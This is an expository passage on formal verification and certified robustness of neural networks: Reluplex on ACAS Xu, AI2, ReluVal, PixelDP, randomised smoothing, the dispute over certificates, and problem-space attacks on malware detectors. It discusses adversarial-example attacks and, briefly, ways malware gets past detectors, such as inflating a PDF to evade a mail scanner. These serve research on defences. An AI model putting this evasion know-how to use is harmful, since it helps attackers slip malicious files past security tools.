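An attacker who tried a million values of x and never saw y exceed 1 would still not have proved that y ≤ 1.5. But if the specification were y ≤ 0.9, the single input x = 1 would refute it.

Once a solver has decided whether each ReLU passes on its input or outputs zero, only linear constraints remain. But the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex (the name combines "ReLU" and "simplex") therefore puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as it can. It treats the values before and after a ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation.

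Katz and colleagues demonstrated this on the same two-ReLU network. They asked whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. In outline, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. This makes y too small, so the algorithm sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. That ReLU's input is still 0, which does not fit an output of 0.5, so it raises the input to 0.5.
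4. The first ReLU's input is equal to x, so x also becomes 0.5. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is consistent.

The answer is x = 0.5, and the algorithm found it without splitting. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the bounds on each variable. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

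Katz and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound and complete, but the proof does not fully apply to their program because the program rounds numbers. They used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

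### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is in general as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

Their proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, a small part of the network computes:

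**1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))**

The result is 1 if at least one term is true, and 0 if all three are false. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. The total reaches n only if a single choice of inputs satisfies every clause, so a verifier that can tell whether the total ever reaches n has solved the puzzle. (Inputs to a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, and Katz and colleagues added a few more ReLUs to force them close to one end or the other.)

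No known method solves every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, every complete verifier will be extremely slow on some networks. But the theorem is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how long a verifier will take on the networks engineers build.

### What the solver proved and refuted

The results for the ten properties are below. Times are totals over all the networks tested, excluding runs that timed out.

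| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Head-on encounter: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Other aircraft ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
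| 5. Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Other aircraft far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9. Other aircraft near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
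| 10. Other aircraft far away, in a narrower range of situations than property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex attempted 171 problems, each consisting of one property on one network. It proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on five. The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. Difficulty depended heavily on how many situations a property covered. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network, but Reluplex timed out on Property 7, which covers every direction, every heading and nearly the full range of distances.

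The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may keep recommending turning even if the other aircraft is far away. The fault was in the specification, and engineers discovered it only because the solver gave them concrete cases to examine.

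General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave five of them eight simple problems on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The best, Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the property security researchers care about, on one network at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. Around one input, Reluplex found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 and proved there was none at 0.025. Around another, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. The researchers also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks, partly because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs.

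All these results concern the advice, not what happens to the aircraft that follow it. Other researchers had analysed a table-based version of ACAS X to identify situations in which following the advice cannot lead to a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with their own but had not done so.

### Measuring an attack against the exact answer

An exact solver can also show how close an attack comes to the best possible one. Nicholas Carlini, who co-developed the attack that broke defensive distillation, studied this with three of the researchers who developed Reluplex. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini and Wagner attack and used Reluplex to search for a closer one. If the attack had changed the pixels by at most 0.04, for example, they could use Reluplex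 to check whether a change of at most 0.02 would also work. They then tried a smaller radius if it did and a larger one if it didn't, until they had found the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

They needed a very small network, so they used one with fewer than 100 hidden nodes, in layers of 24, that classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images and tried to alter each so that the network would classify it as each of the nine other digits in turn, which made 90 problems. They did this for an ordinary network and for one adversarially trained with Madry and colleagues' method. Even at this size, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 problems on the ordinary network under the L∞ distance. Under L1, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, it finished six.

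On average, the attack came close to finding the smallest change possible. On the L∞ problems that Reluplex finished, the attack's changes to the ordinary network's images averaged 0.042, compared with 0.038 for the true minimum. The average gap was about 12% on both networks, but in many individual cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled on a nearby solution and missed a better one elsewhere, and starting it from random points did not help much.

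The comparison also tested adversarial training, for which the only evidence until then had been that it survived attacks. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average minimum change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and colleagues believed that this was the first proof of increased robustness for a defence that had not been designed to be provable. The result holds against any future attack on those images and networks. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the minimum change, by about 13% on average.

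The factor of 4.2 may somewhat overstate the increase. On the ordinary network, Reluplex tended to finish the problems that needed the smallest changes, so the 35 cases are not a representative sample. Across all 90 problems, the smallest changes found, including those from unfinished searches, rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of about 3.3. Those figures are not proven minimums, so neither factor establishes the true increase.

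Carlini and colleagues hoped their results would also be evidence about larger networks. They reasoned that a defence that fails on a large problem would probably fail on a small one too, so success on a small network should raise confidence in the defence. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls their method the "ground truth attack" and credits later researchers with faster exact methods.

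### Tasks without a written specification

ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to verification. Each network has five inputs, all physical quantities with familiar units, so an engineer can describe a head-on encounter in one line. The original table also provides an independent standard for checking the networks' advice. A network that recognises pedestrians has thousands of inputs that mean little individually, and it has no comparable table to be checked against.

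Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification could be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They thought such specifications were hard to write, and perhaps impossible when the task is to match human perception. *Generate and Verify* (2020) says that correct classification of pedestrians cannot be specified in a form a verifier could use. If so, we can infer little from the success with ACAS Xu about the tasks people most often use neural networks for. Researchers have proposed several ways round this problem.

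**Specify the whole system.** Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed writing a specification for the car instead of for its vision network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the example of an automatic emergency braking system:

**at all times, if the car is moving, then distance(car, obstacle) > Δ**

Here Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not refer to pixels or pedestrians, and engineers can write it without knowing how the vision network works. Proving it is harder, because the proof needs a model of everything the car might encounter. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conceded that in city traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. They suggested identifying the assumptions under which the car is safe and having the car check them as it drives.

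Seshia, Desai and colleagues used the braking requirement to limit which images were worth examining when testing the vision network, but they described these limits as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. *VERIFAI* (2019), a software toolkit, takes the same approach and analyses vision components as parts of a complete system. So far, this proposal has been more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none.

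*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts that nobody can fully specify a deep learning model, and recommends writing down conditions that any correct model must meet. Local robustness is one such condition. Seshia, Desai and colleagues listed others, such as that a loan applicant should not do worse than an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. The ACAS Xu properties are also partial, so verification researchers had already accepted this kind of specification. Its weakness is that a network can meet every listed condition and still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

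**A simulator can define the inputs.** Many companies already train or test vision systems on simulated scenes. The position of each pedestrian in a simulated scene is known, so the correct answer is available for every image. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed proving properties for every image a simulator could produce, whereas ordinary testing covers only the images it has produced. *Generate and Verify* describes a similar method. A function called a decoder turns a description of a scene into an image, and the verifier analyses the decoder and the vision network together. Both methods make it possible to state what a correct answer is, but the proof covers only simulated images. Whether it carries over to a real camera depends on how closely the simulator resembles the world.

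*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as the specification. This network would be trained separately to recognise, say, stop signs. A verifier could then check that whenever this second network detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs "decelerate". The authors suggest that regulators might one day supply such reference networks. But the reference network can also be wrong. A stop sign altered to fool the driving network might fool the reference network too, and the verifier would then find no violation.

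Cordeiro and colleagues treat specification partly as a programming-language problem. Verifiers have mostly used a specification format called VNN-LIB, which suits the ACAS Xu properties but little else. Local robustness can be written as a one-line formula, but for an image of a handwritten digit it takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format could also refer to only one network at a time, so a second network could not serve as a specification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.0 removed that restriction in 2026. The competition still included ACAS Xu among its benchmarks.

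A more basic difficulty is what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers think about speeds, switches and stopping distances, while a verifier works with lists of numbers. Suppose a network represents "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. To save time, users commonly specify that the input can be any value between 0 and 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the real system.

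Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let engineers write specifications that are closer to ordinary mathematics and link them directly to a data set. Vehicle also lets them state how real quantities become network inputs, and use a proved property of the network in a larger proof about the surrounding system. This would help engineers prove that correct advice keeps aircraft from colliding, which Katz and colleagues did not do.

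Better specification languages help less with perception tasks. Like Goodfellow and Papernot, Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody can define precisely which inputs a network will meet in use. CAISAR and Vehicle make it easier to specify the usual substitute, a small region around each training example, but they do not define the inputs the network will actually meet.

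## Certified robustness at security conferences and the dispute over its worth

Local robustness is close to what a security researcher wants because it rules out every successful attack that relies on small changes to the input, although it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. In 2018 and 2019, three papers brought proofs of local robustness to the leading security conferences. Researchers call such a proof for a single prediction a certificate. By 2025, some researchers were arguing that certificates, as people use and describe them, may do little for security.

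### AI2: following a whole set of images through a network

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, brought a technique from program analysis to IEEE S&P. Abstract interpretation is an established theory for proving facts about a program on many inputs without running it on each one. AI2 applies it to a network in three steps:

1. Build a geometric shape that contains every image the attacker could produce.
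2. For each layer in turn, compute a new shape that contains everything the layer could output for points in the previous shape.
3. Check whether the final shape lies entirely in the region where one label has the highest score.

If it does, every image in the first shape gets that label. The shapes usually contain extra points that no real image produces, so AI2 is sound but incomplete.

Precision depends on the kind of shape. The simplest is a box, which amounts to interval arithmetic. AI2 works better with zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In the earlier example, two nodes both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. Boxes give the output a range of −1 to 1. With zonotopes, both nodes have the value 0.5 + 0.5u for the same unknown u, so the difference is exactly 0. If a ReLU's input could have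 either sign, AI2 handles the two cases separately and then encloses both results in one new zonotope, which loses some precision. It can also keep several zonotopes separate, which takes longer but proves more.

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks that classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest had 53,000 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, and were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image. Reluplex could not handle convolutional networks. The evaluation allowed any pixel already brighter than a threshold to be brightened by any amount up to white, independently of the others. For one image of an 8, with the threshold at 0.915, this covered 84 pixels and more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images.

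On the convolutional digit network, at a moderate level of brightening, AI2 proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes and none with boxes. Each check took at most a minute and a half. The largest network that Reluplex could also handle had 1,800 neurons. On that network, with a limit of one hour per property, AI2 proved 45 of 60 properties. Reluplex proved none, but it refuted some by finding counterexamples, which AI2 does not search for.

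The claim aimed most directly at security reviewers was that AI2 could certify how well defences work. Gehr and colleagues trained the digit network with three defences, including Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. For each of 20 images, they computed the direction in which the fast gradient sign method would alter the image and measured how far in that direction AI2 could prove that the label stayed the same. The average distance was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.209 for adversarial training, and 0.031 and 0.042 for the other two defences.

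These proofs show that the fast gradient sign method fails on those images at every strength up to the stated distance, which testing could not show. But they do not cover perturbations in other directions, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, published two years earlier, searches in all directions. The same tool can certify a full L∞ ball, so the weakness is in the specification chosen for this experiment.

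### ReluVal: the other aircraft becomes an attacker

At USENIX Security in the same year, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented the verifier ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. They tested it mainly on the ACAS Xu networks. Their paper has a section headed "Threat Model" and treats the aircraft that Katz and colleagues had called the intruder as an attacker, who may choose any speed, distance or angle within the ranges the property states. An attacker who knew of an angle at which the network advises turning the wrong way could approach at that angle.

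Ten of the fifteen properties were the ones Katz and colleagues had checked, with the same formulas. The threat model didn't change the mathematics, but it does give a better reason for wanting a proof. A wrong answer at one rare angle hardly affects the number of collisions if aircraft meet by chance, but a hostile pilot could choose that angle. A drawback of the new framing is that every violation counts as an adversarial example, even though engineers had already decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour.

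ReluVal improves on interval arithmetic by keeping formulas as long as possible. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a toy network that computes a steering angle from an attacker's distance x, between 4 and 6, and approach angle y, between 1 and 5. The property to be verified is that the steering angle never exceeds 20. Two hidden nodes compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second.

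- **Plain intervals.** The first node lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the output appears to lie between 0 and 22. This doesn't prove the property. The value 22 would require x and y to be at their highest for the first node and at their lowest for the second.
- **Symbolic intervals.** ReluVal subtracts the formulas and gets x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. This proves the property.

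ReluVal can carry a formula through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input cannot change sign. Otherwise it uses plain numeric bounds for that node. If the final range is too wide, ReluVal cuts the input range in half and analyses each half. In the toy example, halving the range of y is enough to lower the plain upper bound from 22 to 20. ReluVal estimates which input affects the output most and splits that one first. The pieces are independent, so several processors can work on them at once. Wang and colleagues also rounded every bound outwards so that rounding errors could not make a proof unsound.

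ReluVal settled all fifteen properties and was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex, though the speedup ranged from almost none on property 2 to more than 24,000 times. It finished property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, including the four on which Reluplex timed out.

Wang and colleagues then compared ReluVal with the Carlini and Wagner attack on 40 ACAS Xu problems that had counterexamples. ReluVal found a counterexample in all 40. The attack found one in 24 problems when started from 50 random inputs, and in only six when started from ten, so a tester who relied on it would have passed at least 16 faulty networks. It had done much better on the small digit network, where on average it came close to the smallest possible change. The comparison with ReluVal is a little unfair, because the attack was built to search near a given image and here it had to search a wide range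 of encounters.

ReluVal's proofs were more limited on handwritten digits. It proved a network with 1,024 hidden nodes robust on 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by 1 (presumably one brightness level out of 255), and on 721 when each could change by 2. The share fell quickly towards zero for larger changes, partly because more runs timed out.

ReluVal can also divide an input range into safe and unsafe parts. For one property, it found no counterexample when the other aircraft was between 400 and about 6,400 feet away, and located all the violations at greater distances. Designers could use such results to avoid the dangerous ranges, as Wang and colleagues suggested, but an attacker could also use them to choose where to fly.

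### PixelDP: a guarantee borrowed from privacy

Neither verifier came close to handling the networks that companies used for images. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, presented at IEEE S&P in 2019, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) certified such networks by changing the classifier to make it easy to certify. They cited the fate of defensive distillation as a reason to want defences that end the cycle of attack and repair.

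Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. The publisher adds random noise, calibrated so that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any published result. In its simplest form, if d and d′ are databases that differ in one record, and A is the randomised computation, then for every set S of results:

**P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(A(d′) ∈ S)**

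A small λ gives strong privacy. (Privacy researchers write ε for this number, but here ε already stands for the perturbation radius.) Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that robustness has the same form. If we treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records, the formula means that a small change to the image can change the distribution of the network's outputs only slightly.

Their system, PixelDP, adds noise near the start of the network, runs the network many times with fresh noise, and averages each label's score. An attack no larger than the system was designed for can lower the leading label's average score by at most a factor of e^λ and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. The leading label cannot change if its score is more than e^(2λ) times that of every rival. For example, if λ is 0.5 and an image of a 7 scores 0.7 for "7" and 0.2 for "1", an attacker can at worst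 lower the score for "7" to 0.42 and raise the score for "1" to 0.33, so the label stays the same. With Gaussian noise, which PixelDP used against L2 changes, the leading score must exceed the threshold by a small extra amount.

Differential privacy also ensures that no later computation on the noisy data can weaken the guarantee, so the computation after the noise can be as large and complicated as the designer likes. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lecuyer and colleagues left Google's Inception network almost unchanged, placed a small noisy network in front of it, and briefly retrained the combination.

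PixelDP's reported certified accuracy was 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 0.1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 and 9.2 percentage points, from 77.5% and 95.5%. On a set of house-number photographs, its certified accuracy was 55% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 17% for an earlier certified defence that worked only with smaller networks. Its bounds against L∞ changes were too loose to be practical.

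### Randomised smoothing and the radius formula

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, dropped the privacy theory and found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image x, g considers copies of x in which every pixel has received independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the label that f gives most often:

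**g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)**

Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every image within L2 distance R of x, where:

**R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "7" and the other 10% as "1", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On a digit image with pixels from 0 to 1, a fraudster limited to a total change of size R could change a single pixel by 0.64, or all 784 pixels by about 0.023 each.

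The proof asks which classifier would be the worst one for the defender. Moving the image by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. All we know about f is that it answers "7" on at least 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that the f that loses the most from the move is one with a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that f, the share of copies labelled "7" falls to:

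**Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ)**

In the example, the worst-case classifier's share falls from 90% to 75% after a move of 0.3 and to 50% after a move of 0.64, at which point "1" can tie. Every other classifier does at least as well. Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because beyond R some classifier with the same pA and pB always changes its label.

Nothing in the argument concerns the inside of f, so the method works for a network of any size or design. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact verifiers had not gone beyond about 100,000 activations in 2019, and smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. They measured the share of ImageNet images that their classifiers labelled correctly with a certificate:

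| L2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by eight levels each. More noise allows larger radii but also hides the image's content, so standard accuracy falls.

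### What the failure probability means

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes typical current settings for CIFAR-10. The certifier runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to choose the likely label, and on another 10,000 to count how often that label appears. The count gives a lower bound on pA, with a failure probability of α = 0.001. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. Otherwise the radius is σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound.

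The theorem about the radius has no failure probability. The 0.001 is the maximum probability that unusually favourable noise made the bound on pA too high and the radius too large. It does not mean that one image in a thousand within the radius fools the classifier, or that an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 0.8 when σ = 0.25.

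An error rate of 0.001 is harmless on a fixed test set, where it might add ten unjustified certificates among 10,000 images. It matters more in a deployed service, because the guarantee applies to each certification separately and an attacker can request as many as the service allows. Each request draws new noise, so if the chance of a false certificate were 0.001 every time, an attacker who submitted 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Most false certificates would overstate the radius only slightly, which makes them less useful to the attacker.

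Defenders can make such errors much rarer with moderately more computation. Under the sampling bound that Lecuyer and colleagues used, reducing the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes about 2.4 times as many noisy copies for a ten-label classifier. Reusing the same noise for every request would be a mistake, because the statistics assume that nobody chose the image with knowledge of the noise. An attacker who learned the fixed draws could look for an image on which they give a misleading result. The noise has to stay secret until the image arrives, much like the random draws in the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked.

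### Certified accuracy in 2026

Developers now usually train networks with certification in mind. In certified training, they compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole region around each training image and adjust the weights until even the worst point in the bounds gets the right label. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar approach as future work in 2018.

Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained this way. α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The radii are L∞ distances, so 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to two brightness levels.

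| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
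| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the better network is provably correct on about two-thirds of the images. At 8/255, the figure is just over a third, and even without an attacker the network classifies only 57% of images correctly, compared with 95.5% for Lecuyer and colleagues' undefended network. A company that needed an accurate classifier would be reluctant to give up that much accuracy for a guarantee that covers changes of up to eight brightness levels.

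Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the verifier also left more than twice as many of its images undecided. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 75%, and the normal network's anywhere from 66% to nearly 73%, so the wide one may be more robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy under a strong standard attack alongside certified accuracy. True robust accuracy must lie between the two, since no attack within the radius can succeed on an image with a valid certificate. The 47% accuracy that Madry and colleagues' network kept under attack at about 8/255 cannot be ranked against the 35% here, which is a lower bound for a different network.

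The 35% is better read as what certified training achieves with ordinary ReLU networks, and it is probably not a record. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods have been "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. These methods build networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate.

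For L2 robustness, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods it took from Li, Xie and Li's 2023 IEEE S&P benchmark. Methods that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, still had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet but took nine to twelve times as long.

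### Does a certificate provide security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argued in an ICML paper, "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", that certificates may harm security. Their first objection is that a certificate's radius is strictly a distance within which the predicted label doesn't change, although researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The label itself may be wrong. If a fraudster has already altered a 7 so that a bank's classifier reads it as a 1, the classifier can issue a certificate for "1", and someone looking at the certificate cannot tell whether the image is genuine.

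Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a randomised classifier gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. The classifier is useless, but every image would still be certified, with a radius of about 0.34 when σ = 0.5. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by counting only correct predictions, but the correct labels aren't known when a system is deployed. Cullen and colleagues concluded that users get reliable information only when a certificate is missing.

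This is right about detecting attacks, but a certificate for an altered image is still informative. Suppose the bank receives a scan that its classifier certifies as "1" with a radius of 0.64. If the fraudster changed the scan by less than 0.64, the original also lies within the certified ball, so the classifier would have read it as "1" too and the fraudster gained nothing by changing it. If "1" is wrong, then either the classifier would have misread the original scan or the fraudster changed it by at least 0.64. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction is constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance, but add that it may still be incorrect.

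Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed two uses for certificates, and the first objection affects them differently. In the first use, a system acts only on certified predictions and passes the rest to a person. This protects against attackers who stay within the limit but not against the network's ordinary mistakes, so Lecuyer and colleagues also measured how often certified predictions were correct. In the second use, a developer computes certificates on a test set to find a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The objection doesn't apply here because the test set includes the true labels.

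Li, Xie and Li's 2023 paper systematises the whole field and belongs with the second use. Meng and colleagues describe a survey, evidently an earlier version of the paper, that classified robust training and verification methods and tested more than 20 of them, both exact and probabilistic, with a common toolbox. This kind of comparison makes the best case for certificates, because a better attack within the same radius cannot overturn the ranking, as better attacks have done for uncertified defences.

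However, the lower bound is an average, and it assumes that future images resemble the test set. A certified accuracy of 66% protects a bank if fraudsters alter cheques at random, but a fraudster who can choose which cheque to alter will look for one of the other 34%.

The second objection is that certificates help attackers. An attacker who sees a certificate with a radius of 0.64 knows to skip smaller changes, and Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which certificates guided an attack. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an outsider who can only submit images, but not the white-box attacker that security researchers normally assume, who can compute the certificates on a copy of the network. The extra information cannot produce a successful attack inside a valid radius, but it makes the search outside the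 radius more efficient. This matters when people would not notice a change somewhat larger than the radius, which Cullen and colleagues say is often the case.

Cullen and colleagues' charge of "security theater" is mainly about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A manager who hears that a model is certified may decide that it needs no other protection. Cullen and colleagues accepted the objection that partial protection is better than none, and considered another, that certificates are still research tools for specialists, who can be expected to know their limits. They still thought misunderstanding likely, particularly as the tools spread, but they offered no study of how users interpret certificates. Their call for such studies is sensible, and until someone does them, the claim that certificates make people careless is a conjecture.

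The hardest objection to answer concerns the choice of distance. Cullen and colleagues worked out how much protection a certificate in one distance gives in another. For an image of d numbers, an L2 certificate of radius R covers L∞ changes only up to R/√d. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Changing every value by a single brightness level, which nobody would see, is an L2 change of about 1.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but the smallest radius they listed that covers this change is 2.0, at which they certified 19%.

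Certificates for L∞ have the opposite gap. One with a radius of 8/255 covers faint changes to every pixel but does not cover changing one pixel from black to white. Cullen and colleagues suggested combining certificates for several distances and developing others for inputs such as text, where the natural measure is the number of edits. Even combined certificates would not cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture, because these changes can be large in every such distance while leaving the content easy to recognise.

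## Malware detectors: what a real attacker can change

No single distance describes everything an attacker may do to an image, and for malware, a limit to small distances doesn't describe the attacker's options at all. Malware is software written to do harm, and a malware detector is a classifier that labels files malicious or benign. An attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF past a company's mail scanner doesn't need the new file to resemble the old one. The file only has to open and run its hidden code. The attacker can make a very large change, such as adding a hundred pages of harmless text, but altering one byte of the hidden code may ruin the attack. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that lengthening a PDF to 7,050,000 bytes was enough to get it past Gmail's scanner.

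Most detectors convert a file into features, a list of numbers that describe it, and distances between these lists are misleading too. A PDF is a tree of objects, with branches for its pages, metadata and so on. In one scheme, each feature records whether a particular path exists in the tree. An attacker may find the metadata and pages branches equally easy to rewrite, but rewriting the metadata branch changes at most four features, while rewriting the pages branch can change 1,195.

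### Attacks in the problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper at IEEE S&P in 2020, gave researchers a vocabulary for this situation. The feature space consists of lists of numbers, and the problem space consists of real objects such as programs and PDFs. A problem-space attack alters the real object, and it has to meet four constraints:

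- It uses only changes that the attacker can make automatically. For example, the attacker may be able to add code but not remove it.
- The altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers check this with tests.
- The object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The attack survives any ordinary processing the defender applies first, such as stripping out code that never runs.

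The attacker's task is then:

**find changes T that minimise f(φ(T(z))), such that T(z) meets all four constraints**

Here z is the original file and φ converts a file into features. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack on images, f measures how far the classifier is from giving the answer the attacker wants.

The attacker usually cannot solve this by following gradients. A gradient might show that adding a certain feature would make the file look more benign, but the attacker may not be able to add that feature alone. Adding a function call to a program, for example, also means adding its parameters and whatever code it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features, which can raise or lower the classifier's score.

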